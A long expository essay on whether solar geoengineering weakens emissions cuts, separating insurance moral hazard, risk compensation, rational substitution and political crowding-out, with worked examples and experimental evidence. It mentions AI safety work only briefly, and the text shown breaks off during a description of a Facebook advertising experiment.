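# Moral hazard and mitigation deterrence in the solar geoengineering debate: what the terms mean and which apply to AI safety work

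## Solar geoengineering and the fear that it will weaken emissions cuts

Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting a little sunlight back to space to cool the Earth. Official bodies usually call it solar radiation modification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Solar Radiation Modification* (2025) uses that name for several proposals: particles in the stratosphere, brighter clouds over the sea, more reflective ground or ice, thinner high clouds, and mirrors in space, which are still mostly theoretical. Nobody has yet used any of them at a scale that would change the climate. Interest has grown because cuts in greenhouse-gas emissions, which the climate literature calls "mitigation", are falling short. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing from Britain's national academy of science, cites a UN projection that current policies will lead to peak warming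 of about 3.1°C this century. The Paris Agreement aims to hold warming well below 2°C.

Many people worry that the idea of solar geoengineering will itself make this shortfall worse, because governments, companies and the public may cut emissions less if they think cooling is available. Critics usually call this "moral hazard", a term borrowed from insurance, but they use it for at least four different claims, some of which could be true while others are false. Critics now make a similar charge against AI safety work, which is research and engineering intended to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Whether that charge is right also depends on which claim they have in mind.

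### What cooling does and what it leaves in place

Stratospheric aerosol injection is the solar geoengineering method researchers know most about. Aircraft or some other carrier would release sulphur dioxide high in the atmosphere, where it turns into tiny sulphate particles that spread on the wind and scatter some of the incoming sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect for a few years. Mount Pinatubo released about 18 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991. According to the Royal Society, keeping the planet about 1°C cooler would take 8 to 16 million tonnes every year.

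Solar geoengineering appeals mainly because it would act quickly. Surface temperature would respond within a couple of years, although natural variability would delay confident detection. No other known method could begin to lower it so soon. Emissions cuts take decades to have much effect because the carbon dioxide already in the air stays there. Solar geoengineering also looks cheap. *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (Blackstock, Battisti and colleagues, 2009) reported estimates of around $30 billion a year, about 0.05% of world output at the time. That figure covers the direct cost of deployment but not any damage the cooling might do.

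Solar geoengineering would cool the planet without removing the carbon dioxide that warms it, so the oceans would keep absorbing the gas and becoming more acidic. It would also reduce average rainfall more than emissions cuts that lowered the temperature by the same amount. Some regions could have worse changes in rainfall than they would without the cooling, and nobody can yet tell from climate models which ones.

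Stopping is also a problem. Sulphate particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or so, but much of the carbon dioxide lasts for centuries, so someone has to keep replacing the particles, probably for many decades. If they stop, the accumulated greenhouse gases exert their full effect again, and the temperature climbs towards the level it would have reached with no cooling at all. The Royal Society expects at least half of the masked warming to return within the first decade and nearly all of it within one or two decades. In one set of simulations, run on four climate models, injections of 5 million tonnes a year begin in 2020 and end abruptly in 2070. Temperatures over land and sea then rise rapidly to where they would have been without the injections.

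If injections stopped suddenly, the planet would warm rapidly, an effect researchers call termination shock or the termination effect. The speed of the warming would be dangerous because many ecosystems could not keep up. Losing as little as 0.4°C of cooling at once would warm the planet faster over a decade than it has warmed in recent decades. A break of a few months to a year should not cause this harm if injections then resume.

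The size of the shock depends on how much warming the particles were masking, which in turn depends on emissions. While net carbon dioxide emissions stay above zero, operators must keep increasing the injections to hold the same temperature, which increases the potential rebound. This has led researchers to consider "peak-shaving", in which temporary cooling lowers the peak of a period of excess warming while emissions fall. The Royal Society and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, regard cooling as at best a supplement to emissions cuts. *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification* (Erbach, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, likewise presents it as a possible complement. But the cooling can be temporary only if emissions do fall. If the prospect of cooling slows the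 cuts, the world will depend on the particles for longer and face a larger shock if the injections stop.

### Discussing, researching and deploying

The objection, put simply, is that discussing, researching or deploying solar geoengineering will lead to smaller emissions cuts. These are three separate triggers, but people easily confuse them. A Royal Society briefing records concerns both that "even considering" solar geoengineering could undermine emissions cuts and that research might distract from them.

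Deployment is the most direct way that solar geoengineering could weaken emissions cuts. A government that has watched temperatures fall has less reason to pay for further cuts, and voters may press it less hard to make them. This argument assumes that temperatures have already fallen, so it applies to a computer simulation of aerosol chemistry only with a further premise, for instance that research makes deployment more likely, or that people will relax their efforts now because they expect cooling later. Either premise may be true, but evidence about deployment does not establish it.

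Blackstock and colleagues divide research into laboratory and computer work, field experiments, and monitored deployment, with the risks rising at each step. They argue that its effect on emissions policy would depend on what it found. If the side effects proved severe or unpredictable, cooling would have little bearing on emissions policy. If they proved mild, cooling would look more like a substitute for emissions cuts, though ocean acidification and the long dependence on cooling would still count against it. The group concluded that nobody could yet say that encouraging research discourages emissions cuts. This was opinion, since most members were physical scientists who considered the politics outside their expertise. The group's convener, Steven Koonin, was chief scientist at BP during the study, and the group felt obliged to address this in its report, conceding that readers might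 suspect anyone from an oil company of wanting to distract the world from emissions.

The broadest version of the objection is that merely talking about solar geoengineering could weaken emissions cuts. Wagner and Merk, in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, describe the usual worry as one about the "mere mention" of cooling. Taken strictly, this objection also applies to public campaigns against research, since they mention cooling to a wide audience. It also gives little reason to single out research, because newspapers and novels can spread the idea too. A critic can reasonably reply that a funded programme lends the idea a credibility that talk alone does not, but that claim needs evidence about research programmes.

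Research is also the part of solar geoengineering now under way. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a £57 million programme that includes small outdoor experiments, and its Natural Environment Research Council has another £10 million for modelling. Anyone who wants to halt this work because it might weaken emissions cuts needs an argument that applies to research specifically.

### How the worry got its name

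In 1965, a panel of President Johnson's science advisers wrote the first high-level American assessment of the carbon dioxide problem. They proposed studying deliberate countermeasures, such as scattering reflective particles on the sea, and estimated that a 1% change in reflectivity would cost about $500 million a year, which they did not think excessive. They did not mention burning less fossil fuel, and showed no worry that countermeasures would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

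Keith's long review of the field, *Geoengineering the Climate* (2000), recounts this episode and describes later assessments that were much more wary. The US National Academy of Sciences did give geoengineering a chapter in 1992 and noted how cheap some options looked, but the IPCC's 1995 assessment gave it three pages. Meanwhile, policy analysts were arguing over whether public reports should include it at all, because some feared that policymakers would take it too seriously and put off emissions cuts.

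Keith called this fear "moral hazard", and Wagner and Merk credit his review with bringing the term into debates about geoengineering. In *Green Moral Hazards*, Wagner and Zizzamia (2021) connect the term to an early habit of presenting geoengineering as insurance against climate catastrophe. People who have insurance may take less care to avoid the harm it covers.

Keith asks whether "mere knowledge" of a method that was demonstrably cheap and low in risk would weaken the political will to deal with climate change. He notes that collective insurance can encourage behaviour that benefits the individual at society's expense, and he ascribes "an analogous hazard" to geoengineering if it leads to too little investment in emissions cuts. He does not say who the insurer would be in this analogy, or what conduct the insurer would fail to see.

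Keith's two examples depart from his opening question. In one, cheap biological stores of carbon encourage governments to postpone emissions cuts, and the stores then leak. In the other, set two or three decades ahead, countries have agreed to cap carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million and later bring it below 450. Cutting emissions then proves more expensive than expected, and the climate more sensitive. The coalition behind the treaty is barely strong enough to meet its targets, and someone proposes a temporary sunshade in space to cover the worst years. Keith accepts that the sunshade might be the best policy for society and still pose a moral hazard, if deploying it encourages countries to retreat from the agreed cuts.

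So within a page, the trigger shifts from knowing about a method to having one to using it. The feared harm also changes, from governments relying on something that fails to a fragile coalition breaking up. In the review's economics section, Keith treats geoengineering as a fallback whose existence "permits more confidence in adopting a moderate response" to climate change. A smaller effort to cut emissions seems prudent on this view, and he does not call it a hazard.

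Keith also suspected that the fear partly explained why so few people had studied the subject seriously. Wagner and Merk suggest that it may be the single most important reason for a taboo on research that lasted until 2006. That is hard to check, and Blackstock and colleagues list the fear as one of four reasons. The other three are that scientists thought the climate too complex to tamper with safely, expected countries to quarrel over the right temperature, and objected on ethical grounds to managing nature. Some research continued, including a climate-model experiment, new when Keith discussed it, that dimmed the sun by 1.8% to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide.

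Research on solar geoengineering picked up after a 2006 essay by Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and the argument about moral hazard grew with it. Air pollution kills people and also cools the planet, so cleaning the air would save lives but remove some of that cooling. Crutzen asked whether particles placed in the stratosphere might replace it.

### Five questions and four senses

Wagner and Merk call the name a misnomer. Economists normally use "moral hazard" for bad incentives between two parties, such as an insurer and a customer, and Wagner and Merk think "crowding out" describes the climate case better. Wagner and Zizzamia are more accommodating. Where one decision-maker both adopts the protection and takes the risk, they prefer "risk compensation", but they think that a government which supplies a protective technology to others comes closer to the insurance case. A critic's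 choice of label is therefore a poor guide to the claim behind it. Five questions work better:

1. Who chooses? A planner who weighs every cost, a driver who picks a speed and a parliament full of competing interests reach their decisions in different ways.
2. Who bears the loss if things go wrong? It may fall on the chooser, on an insurer who agreed to cover it, or on people who agreed to nothing, such as later generations.
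3. Is the conduct hidden? An insurer cannot watch every customer lock the door, whereas other countries can estimate a country's emissions fairly well.
4. Is anyone mistaken? People may cut emissions less because they overrate cooling, or they may do so with an accurate idea of what it can do.
5. What is the baseline, the level of emissions cuts against which the critic measures a reduction or delay? The cuts a government would have made anyway, the cuts it has promised and the cuts it ought to make can lie far apart.

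The charge that solar geoengineering will weaken emissions cuts has four senses. In insurance moral hazard, a party takes less care because another party bears its losses and cannot fully observe its conduct. In risk compensation, people who have become safer take more risks, which offsets part, all or more than all of the safety gain. In rational substitution, a well-informed decision-maker cuts emissions less because cooling has lowered the benefit of each further cut. In political crowding-out, the prospect of one response weakens the coalitions, funding, attention or laws that support another, regardless of what any single planner would choose.

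Much of the recent literature uses the umbrella term "mitigation deterrence" instead of "moral hazard" for any process by which considering another climate response reduces or delays desirable emissions cuts. The term avoids the insurance analogy, but deciding which cuts are "desirable" still requires answering the fifth question.

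## Moral hazard as insurance economists define it

"Moral hazard" was insurers' jargon long before economists took it up, and even the insurers could not agree on what it meant. One commentator complained in 1885 that the phrase "involves rather a jumble of ideas than a definite perception", and another, nine years later, called it "of loose application". As Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021) show in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, some writers used it for owners who burned down their own property to collect the insurance, or who took out a policy with that in mind. Others used it for carelessness or bad character. Insurers even applied it to people. They refused to cover "moral hazards", meaning customers of bad character, and they also tried to write contracts that would not tempt good ones, according to Lin (2013), in *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*

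### From bad character to hidden action

Kenneth Arrow applied the term "moral hazard" to health insurance in his 1963 paper *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*. He started from the principle that insurance works best when the insured person has no control over the event it covers. Real policies never quite meet that condition. A fire may be mostly bad luck, but carelessness makes one more likely, and arson is possible. Illness may be bad luck too, but the cost of treating it depends partly on which doctor the patient chooses and how much care the patient wants.

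Insurers already had partial remedies. Some made patients pay a share of each bill, which is called coinsurance. Insurers also relied on doctors to certify that a treatment was necessary, but Arrow thought this a poor check because doctors may prescribe something more expensive for convenience or to please the patient. He still called the case for insurance "overwhelming" and wanted governments to provide it where markets did not.

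Mark Pauly, another economist, replied in 1968 that moral hazard had little to do with morality. The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, quotes his view that economists could analyse the problem with "orthodox economic tools". A patient who sees the doctor more often when an insurer is paying is just responding to a lower price. Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard* describes Pauly's key insight as the idea that full coverage may not be best, because it leads people to use more care, which everyone pays for through higher premiums, and some people would sensibly prefer a cheaper policy or none. Arrow still thought rational conduct could be open to moral criticism, and gave the example of Judas Iscariot, whose betrayal was both rational and profitable.

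Economists now distinguish two forms of moral hazard. An insured person may take less care before a loss, which makes the loss more likely, or may spend more on repairing the damage afterward. Arrow and Pauly argued mainly about the second form, but the charge against solar geoengineering concerns the first, because emissions cuts are meant to prevent damage.

In 1984 Arrow described the general problem as "hidden action", in which an agent does something that changes the odds of a good or bad outcome and a principal cannot observe it. In insurance, the customer is the agent and the insurer is the principal. Insurance moral hazard is hidden action by the customer when the insurer bears the losses. It excludes facts about the customer that are not actions, such as a poor medical history, which older usage sometimes included.

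The economists' definition also covers carelessness, which some insurance writers prefer to call "morale hazard". In their usage, an owner who sets fire to the building is a moral hazard, and one who stops checking the wiring is a morale hazard. Lockley and Coffman (2016), in *Distinguishing morale hazard from moral hazard in geoengineering*, surveyed the legal, economic and insurance literature and concluded that writers on geoengineering generally misapply "moral hazard". They suggest this confusion may explain why the expected effect has been hard to detect in experiments. In a 2021 post to a geoengineering discussion group, Lockley summarised the distinction as malfeasance versus recklessness and said the usage had been established for centuries.

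The complaints of 1885 and 1894 seem to contradict that last claim. It is also unclear how a label could spoil an experiment, since people respond to what they learn about cooling, whatever researchers call the response. But the distinction helps to sort the accusations. Critics mostly expect governments to make less effort to cut emissions, which is morale hazard in the insurers' terms and moral hazard in the economists'. Hardly anyone suspects governments of deliberately warming the planet so that they can cool it again. An oil company that promoted cooling so that it could keep selling oil would be closer to the insurers' idea of malfeasance.

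### A warehouse with and without sprinklers

Suppose a warehouse worth 100 has a 10% chance of burning down this year, and sprinklers costing 3 would cut that chance to 4%. An owner with no insurance installs them because they reduce her expected loss by 6, from 10 to 4. Her total expected cost is then 7, which is 3 for the sprinklers plus the remaining expected loss of 4.

Now suppose an insurer agrees to cover the whole loss but cannot tell whether the warehouse has working sprinklers. The owner would pay 3 for them and gain nothing, because the insurer bears the loss from any fire. She leaves them out, and the combined expected cost to her and the insurer rises from 7 to 10. An insurer that expects this will charge at least 10 for the policy, so the owner pays for her own lack of care. She would be better off if she could prove that she had installed the sprinklers.

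If an inspector could confirm whether a warehouse had sprinklers, the insurer could charge 4 for a warehouse with them and 10 for one without. The owner would then install sprinklers and pay 7 in total for them and the insurance, even though the insurer still covered the entire loss. So the waste arises because the insurer both bears the loss and can't observe what the owner does. Many definitions mention only who bears the loss. *What do we mean when we talk about the moral hazard of geoengineering?*, for example, defines moral hazard as insured people taking more risk because they no longer bear the full consequences. This describes the temptation but doesn't explain why the insurer fails to deal with it in the contract.

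An insurer that cannot inspect the building can set a deductible, so that the owner pays the first part of any loss herself. Sprinklers make a fire six percentage points less likely, so with a deductible of D they save her 0.06 × D on average. That exceeds their cost of 3 if D is above 50. With a deductible of 60, she installs them and expects to pay 2.4 towards fires, while the insurer expects to pay 1.6 and can charge her that much as a premium. Including the 3 for the sprinklers, her expected total is again 7.

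However, she still has a 4% chance of losing 60, the sort of loss she bought insurance to avoid. A cautious owner might prefer to pay 10 for full cover and go without the sprinklers. Moral hazard makes insurance more expensive, but that does not mean people should do without insurance. The philosopher Benjamin Hale goes further and argues that moral hazard is not in itself wrong. *Moral Dimensions of Moral Hazards* (Braynen 2013) disputes this.

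Insurers can also charge more to customers with bad records, which is called experience rating. Lin cites research on workers' compensation, in which higher benefits go with more reported accidents and longer claims but not necessarily with more injuries. Researchers credit experience rating with limiting injuries, since employers with poor safety records pay higher premiums. Car insurance seems to have had a larger effect in one study, where traffic deaths rose by 2% for every percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers. Other studies found weaker effects, perhaps because insured drivers still have reason to avoid serious injuries, which a payout does not make up for.

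Lin draws on this evidence, and on similar findings about flood insurance and bank guarantees, to argue for a presumption that geoengineering will also create moral hazard. The evidence shows that people respond to incentives, but some of the strongest of it concerns what patients do after they fall ill, and the findings on care taken beforehand are more limited. Grignon and colleagues report that health economists often treat reduced care beforehand as a minor issue, because no insurance policy can cover pain or death. In all these cases an insurer or a government stands ready to pay, and one has to identify who would do so for climate damage before applying the presumption to geoengineering.

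### One society that both emits and cools

In the simplest case, a single society emits greenhouse gases, suffers the warming and would pay for the cooling, so there is no separate insurer. A commenter raised this case with John Halstead, a researcher who had written about solar geoengineering and moral hazard, in an online discussion of his work. In insurance, the commenter wrote, one party pays another to cover damage that the first can partly control. With geoengineering, the same governments would be both the insured and the insurer. The commenter thought this looked like ordinary substitution, as between solar and geothermal energy, and that anyone who expected it to do net harm would have to explain why governments would respond irrationally.

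Halstead conceded that the term "moral hazard" was technically wrong. He used it in a blog post because people generally know what it means, but his paper called the worry the "mitigation obstruction argument". He thought it was an open question how irrationally people and governments would respond to research.

The commenter was right about the definition. Suppose the warehouse owner has no insurance but buys a powerful pump that would limit the damage from any fire to 40. The sprinklers would now save her 6% of 40, or 2.4, but still cost 3. She leaves them out, just as the insured owner did, but any loss is now hers and there is no insurer to hide her choice from. If the pump fails, she will regret the decision because she misjudged the pump. A deductible would not help, since she already pays for the whole loss. A driver who speeds up because his car protects him better, a response made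 famous by the economist Sam Peltzman, is in much the same position as long as he risks only himself.

An insurance policy involves a second party, the insurer, whose funds cover the loss. People often call geoengineering an insurance policy, which has obscured this requirement. Wagner and Zizzamia think the comparison brings geoengineering close to the textbook definition of moral hazard. But people also call a spare tyre insurance, and cooling held in reserve by the society that would use it resembles a spare tyre, because neither involves a second party.

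Jebari and colleagues give two more reasons why a government's position differs from an insurer's. First, they argue that an insurer can decide only how to design and price its insurance, given that customers will take less care, whereas a government that supplies cooling can also use other policies to keep emissions down. Second, the most worrying substitution of cooling for emissions cuts happens when governments first choose their policies, and nothing prevents them from choosing both.

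The first reason somewhat understates what insurers can do, since they can inspect buildings and turn customers away. Governments still have far more control over emissions than an insurer has over sprinklers, but they may not use it. Their ability to tax carbon after deploying cooling is unlikely to reassure a critic who doubts that they will tax it today.

### When the losses fall on someone else

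In real societies, the people who emit, the people who bear the damage and the people who pay are not all the same. When emitters don't bear the damage themselves, the insurance reading becomes more plausible, but a simpler reading is that the damage is an externality. Economists use that term for a cost that falls on people outside a decision, and pollution is the usual example. If everyone can see what the polluter is doing, there is no hidden action to deal with, and a government can tax the pollution, limit it or make the polluter pay for the damage.

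Treating laws and social norms as a contract among everyone would stretch "moral hazard" to cover such cases. Burning coal would then be a moral hazard even if nobody had thought of cooling the planet, so the charge would no longer be about geoengineering.

**Present and future generations.** People alive today emit carbon dioxide, and later generations will suffer most of the harm. If today's governments also rely on future cooling, later generations will have to maintain it for decades, live with more acidic oceans and bear the risk of termination shock. They would bear this risk as an insurer does, but without having agreed to it or received a premium.

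Even without cooling, emitters already leave most of the damage from warming to others, so it is not obvious what cooling would add. One answer is that it would protect them from the part they still bear. Some of the damage occurs within their own lifetimes, which gives them a reason to cut emissions, much as a deductible gives the warehouse owner a reason to buy sprinklers. Because cooling acts quickly, early deployment would in effect remove the deductible for the present generation while leaving much of the long-term burden in place.

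Little of the conduct is hidden, since later generations will be able to look up how much their predecessors emitted. But they will find out too late to do anything about it, and no contract can make people who have died share a loss with people who were not yet born. The nearest substitute is a rule that the present generation imposes on itself. Lin suggests making geoengineering contingent on progress with emissions cuts and adaptation, much as an insurer might require sprinklers before covering a building. But a government facing dangerous heat in 2070 would find it hard to deny its citizens cooling because an earlier government had missed its targets. If people today expect that government to give way, the rule will have little effect on their behavior.

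**High emitters and vulnerable countries.** Rich, high-emitting countries might cool the planet to suit themselves and then cut emissions less, while poorer countries suffered any harmful changes in rainfall. The poorer countries would bear the loss without having sold anyone insurance, so this is mainly an externality. It looks more like insurance if one group of countries pays for the cooling and the others take advantage of it by emitting more. Lin mentions a similar worry that international bailouts may have encouraged indebted countries to borrow too much.

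Other countries can largely observe the conduct that matters most, a country's emissions. They cannot see how hard its government is trying to reduce them, and emissions may fall because of a recession, but an agreement can set conditions on emissions without examining motives. It would be harder to establish who had caused a particular drought, because a government accused of causing it could blame natural variability. Everyone would have seen what the government did, but its consequences would be uncertain.

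In theory, high emitters could face something like a deductible by paying into a fund in proportion to their emissions, as employers with bad safety records pay higher premiums. The charge would have to reflect the damage from those emissions, because cooling looks so cheap that dividing its direct cost among emitters would give them little reason to emit less. An insurer can refuse to cover a customer who rejects its terms, but a vulnerable country has no such power over a large emitter. Nobody can withhold global cooling from one country while supplying it to the rest.

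Wagner and Merk expect vested interests to use solar geoengineering as another excuse for doing too little about emissions. In the insurance sense of moral hazard, a company keeps investing in oil and gas because it expects governments to deal with the resulting heat. The public pays for the cooling and bears any remaining damage, while shareholders keep the profits. Banks behaved similarly when they took excessive risks because they expected governments to rescue them.

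Companies provide clearer examples of hidden conduct than either of the previous cases. A company may lobby privately against emissions cuts or quietly abandon research into alternatives. It also knows more than regulators about what changing its business would cost, although economists class that as hidden information rather than hidden action. Emissions are harder to hide, because governments can measure how much fuel companies sell. A carbon tax would therefore make a company bear part of the loss even if its lobbying stayed secret. Liability for climate damage could do the same, much as some people hope that liability for harm will make AI developers more careful. But liability would be a weak deterrent for a company that expects to go out of business or pay out its profits before the claims arrive.

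The case Wagner and Zizzamia put forward comes closest to the insurance model. A government pays to hold temperatures down, and its citizens feel free to drive more or insulate their homes less. The government, or the taxpayers who fund it, plays the role of the insurer. It cannot observe every journey or thermostat, so some of the citizens' conduct is hidden from it.

It also has an unusually good remedy in a fuel tax, which charges people for each litre they burn without the government needing to know where they drove or why. The warehouse insurer would not need a deductible if it could charge directly for the risk in the same way. So where the insurance model fits best, finding the political will to tax people is harder than observing what they do.

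Wagner and Zizzamia extend this example to a government's choice to advertise or suppress the existence of a technology. The parallel with insurance is weaker here because a government that publicises cooling, or pays scientists to study it, has not yet taken on anyone's losses. It might still encourage risk-taking if people understood it to be promising future protection. Lin similarly notes that implied promises of rescue encouraged banks to take risks before any new bailout had occurred. A research grant is a much weaker promise than a history of bailouts, so a critic applying the insurance argument to research would need to show that companies or households actually treat a grant as a promise of protection.

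## Risk compensation: taking more risk when protected

Risk compensation means taking more risks after becoming safer. For example, a driver who fits better brakes may start taking corners faster. Unlike someone with insurance, he bears most of the remaining risk himself, and he would have the same reason to speed up even if someone were monitoring his speed.

A deductible would not slow the driver down, because he already bears the loss. A speed limit might, and so might improving the brakes without his noticing. Lin cites a review by James Hedlund, who concluded that people compensate for some safety measures and not for others. According to Hedlund, whether they compensate depends partly on how visible the measure is, how much it changes their sense of danger, what motivates them, and how much control they have over the risk.

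Compensating can be a reasonable choice. The driver gets home sooner, and if he judges the brakes correctly and endangers nobody else, he is better off even if he is no safer. Compensating becomes a problem when he overrates the brakes or hits a pedestrian.

### Peltzman and the seat belt

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made carmakers fit seat belts for every occupant. It also required energy-absorbing steering columns, tougher windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Lave and Weber suggested in 1970 that drivers' behaviour might offset the benefits of such devices, and Sam Peltzman tested the idea in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975). He estimated how many people would have died without the regulations, compared that figure with the actual death toll, and could find no benefit. He concluded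 that drivers had probably begun to take more risks.

Accounts differ on who was harmed by the riskier driving. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), Peltzman recalls that the regulations caused more accidents but made them less harmful, so about as many drivers died as before. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, describes him as concluding that deaths outside cars offset the lives saved inside them. The result is partly an externality if Robertson's description is right, because drivers kept their safety gain while more pedestrians died, whereas in Peltzman's recollection drivers lost that gain through their own accidents.

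### Partial, full and excess offset

Suppose a device cuts deaths per mile by 40%. If people drive as far as before, deaths also fall by 40%. If they respond by driving 25% more, deaths fall by only 25%, because 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75. This is partial offset, since the extra driving cancels 15 of the 40 percentage points. If driving rises by about 67%, deaths return to their original level, which is full offset. Any larger rise produces excess offset. With 80% more driving, for example, deaths would be 8% higher than without the device.

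If a device cuts deaths per mile by a fraction *r*, deaths increase only if driving grows by more than *r*/(1 − *r*). Driving about 11% more would cancel a 10% reduction, but people would have to drive ten times as far as before to cancel a 90% reduction. The same reasoning applies to speed or carelessness, which are harder to measure than miles.

Peltzman found full or nearly full offset, but later researchers have mostly found less. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, detected some extra risk-taking, but the engineering benefits seemed to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, reran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offset and a substantial fall in deaths. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *New estimates of offsetting behavior and their implications for automobile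 safety regulation*, could estimate the effect only imprecisely.

*An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) reports that most tests find some offset, but that they use aggregate data. National totals cannot show whether the drivers with safer cars were the ones taking more risks.

Formula One is an exception. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties about the same. Racing drivers know their cars very well, control their own speed and make a living by driving as fast as they can survive. By the factors on Hedlund's list, they are about as likely to compensate as anyone could be, unlike a commuter stuck behind a lorry.

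Peltzman now calls his seat-belt research "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it to redo it. He thinks his critics dispute only the size of the offset, which somewhat understates their criticism, given what Garbacz found. He has never advised anyone to leave a seat belt off. Wagner and Merk point out that people had similar fears about condoms and Benjamin Franklin's fire brigade in Philadelphia, and that both saved lives anyway. Their examples are all successes, so they do not show how often such fears prove right.

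### One emitter among eight billion

A driver's speed greatly affects the driver's own chance of dying, but a person's emissions have almost no effect on the warming that person will experience. Suppose climate change will cost someone $10,000 over her lifetime, and that she causes an average share of it, about one eight-billionth. Giving up all her emissions would save her roughly a ten-thousandth of a cent, or half that if cooling halved the damage, and neither sum is enough to motivate her to insulate her loft.

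The usual mechanism of risk compensation is therefore very weak for individuals, because they have almost no self-interested motive to cut emissions that cooling could reduce. People who fly less or eat less meat to protect the climate must have other reasons, such as worry about their grandchildren, guilt, or a wish to set an example. Cooling might weaken these reasons. Someone who thinks scientists have the problem under control may feel less guilty about flying, or be less willing to vote for a carbon tax.

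Critics who talk about risk compensation by the public need a claim of this kind, about feelings and political support. That claim is harder to establish than the one about drivers because it is less obvious which way people's feelings will shift. Large countries differ from individuals because their own emissions noticeably affect the damage they suffer, but a government that weighs this is closer to rational substitution than to risk compensation.

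### Why Lin expects people to relax

Lin classes both insurance moral hazard and risk compensation as "reactive risk", in which people's responses to a decision change the chance of a bad outcome. He admits that neither fits geoengineering perfectly, so he draws on psychology to argue that people are likely to view it too favorably.

Part of Lin's case concerns ordinary errors of judgement. People tend to underestimate their chance of coming to harm, and to focus on how large a benefit could be while neglecting how likely it is. Because stratospheric particles could cool the planet quickly and cheaply, people may pay little attention to the danger to the ozone layer or the monsoons. When something seems very beneficial, people also tend to assume that it carries little risk, as they do with antibiotics and X-rays. Lin worries that merely calling geoengineering a "solution" could make it seem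 safer than it is.

Cooling the planet also offers a feeling of control, because a handful of countries could do it. Cutting emissions requires many people to cooperate over a long time, and any one of them may feel that their own effort is pointless.

Lin finds some support in a British public dialogue reported in 2010. Participants described stratospheric particles as "easy to switch off" and "controllable", although the organisers had told them about the method's difficulties. Stopping the injections would be easy, but participants seem to have disregarded the termination shock that could follow. Some also wanted to combine geoengineering with emissions cuts, which the organisers found reassuring. Lin replies that these comments were about milder methods, such as making charcoal from plant matter to store its carbon, and that nobody would mistake such methods for a complete answer. The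 group was small, and the organisers called their findings only indicative.

Lin's other argument draws on cultural cognition, the theory that people interpret evidence about risk in ways that fit their view of how society should work. The law professor Dan Kahan helped develop it. Americans who favour hierarchy and individual self-reliance tend to doubt that global warming is serious, partly because the proposed remedies involve regulation and international institutions. Lin expects them to prefer geoengineering because it suggests human ingenuity and mastery over nature.

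This plausibly explains why people might overrate cooling, but it does not establish that they would then support emissions cuts less. Many of the biases Lin describes already make people complacent about climate change, with or without cooling. Under the cultural argument, the people most attracted to cooling would be those who now support emissions cuts the least, so they have little support to withdraw. They could still use cooling as an argument against other people's climate policies, but that would be political crowding-out rather than risk compensation.

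### The inverse effect

Hearing about solar geoengineering might also make people more worried. Someone who learns that scientists are seriously considering spraying sulphur into the stratosphere may conclude that climate change is worse than she thought. She may also dislike the idea enough to want faster emissions cuts to avoid it. Researchers call this the inverse effect, or "crowding in".

In a 2016 experiment, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz gave about 650 people in Germany a chance to spend their own money on carbon offsets, which pay for emissions reductions elsewhere. Those who were told about solar geoengineering bought more offsets, possibly because it frightened them. Some laboratory games have since had similar results. Reynolds (2019), in *Solar Geoengineering and Emissions Abatement*, reports that opinion studies consistently fail to suggest that people would do less to reduce emissions,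 and often suggest that they would do more.

Lin is sceptical, citing the history of adaptation, which means adjusting to a changed climate, for instance by building sea defences. Policymakers once avoided the subject because they feared it would weaken emissions cuts. They now discuss it freely, but the prospect of flooded coasts has not produced a rush to cut emissions. Lin thinks a scheme that sounds cheap and effective is even less likely to do so. He concedes that there is also little evidence of harm from adaptation in this history, because emissions cuts were faltering anyway.

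Another objection, which Duncan McLaren makes in Issues in Science and Technology's *Solar Climate Intervention*, is that people can become more concerned about the climate without becoming more supportive of emissions cuts. He writes that the German participants did support stronger measures, but that an American experiment showed only that some people expressed more concern after hearing of a response that would not restrict their emissions. These people may find a problem easier to admit when the remedy requires no sacrifice from them.

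An experiment by Kahan and colleagues is open to a similar criticism. They reported that information about geoengineering, presented in a fictional newspaper article, reduced polarisation over climate change. Skeptical Science's *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* objects that the article expressed no doubt that geoengineering would work and said it would spare consumers and businesses the heavy cost of regulation, which is more than even supporters of geoengineering claim.

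The direction of the effect seems to depend on how favorably cooling is described. *Navigating Plan C*, from the solar geoengineering information service SRM360, describes a study in which people supported emissions cuts less after reading that cooling was a "great solution" that left little else to do. A neutral description, which presented cooling as a risky complement to emissions cuts, had no such effect. If fear produces the inverse effect, that effect may not last. Most participants in these studies had only just heard of a rather alarming idea, and people who had lived with successful cooling for ten years might no longer find it alarming.

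### Asking 340,000 people on Facebook

Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, tried to measure what people do when they come across geoengineering in ordinary life. They bought Facebook advertisements in the name of a large American environmental organisation, which took part on condition of anonymity. Each person saw at most one version of the advertisement. They counted how many people "liked" the organisation's page, which their friends could see, or signed up for its newsletter, which was private but took more effort. Across three experiments, the advertisements reached about 340,000 people.

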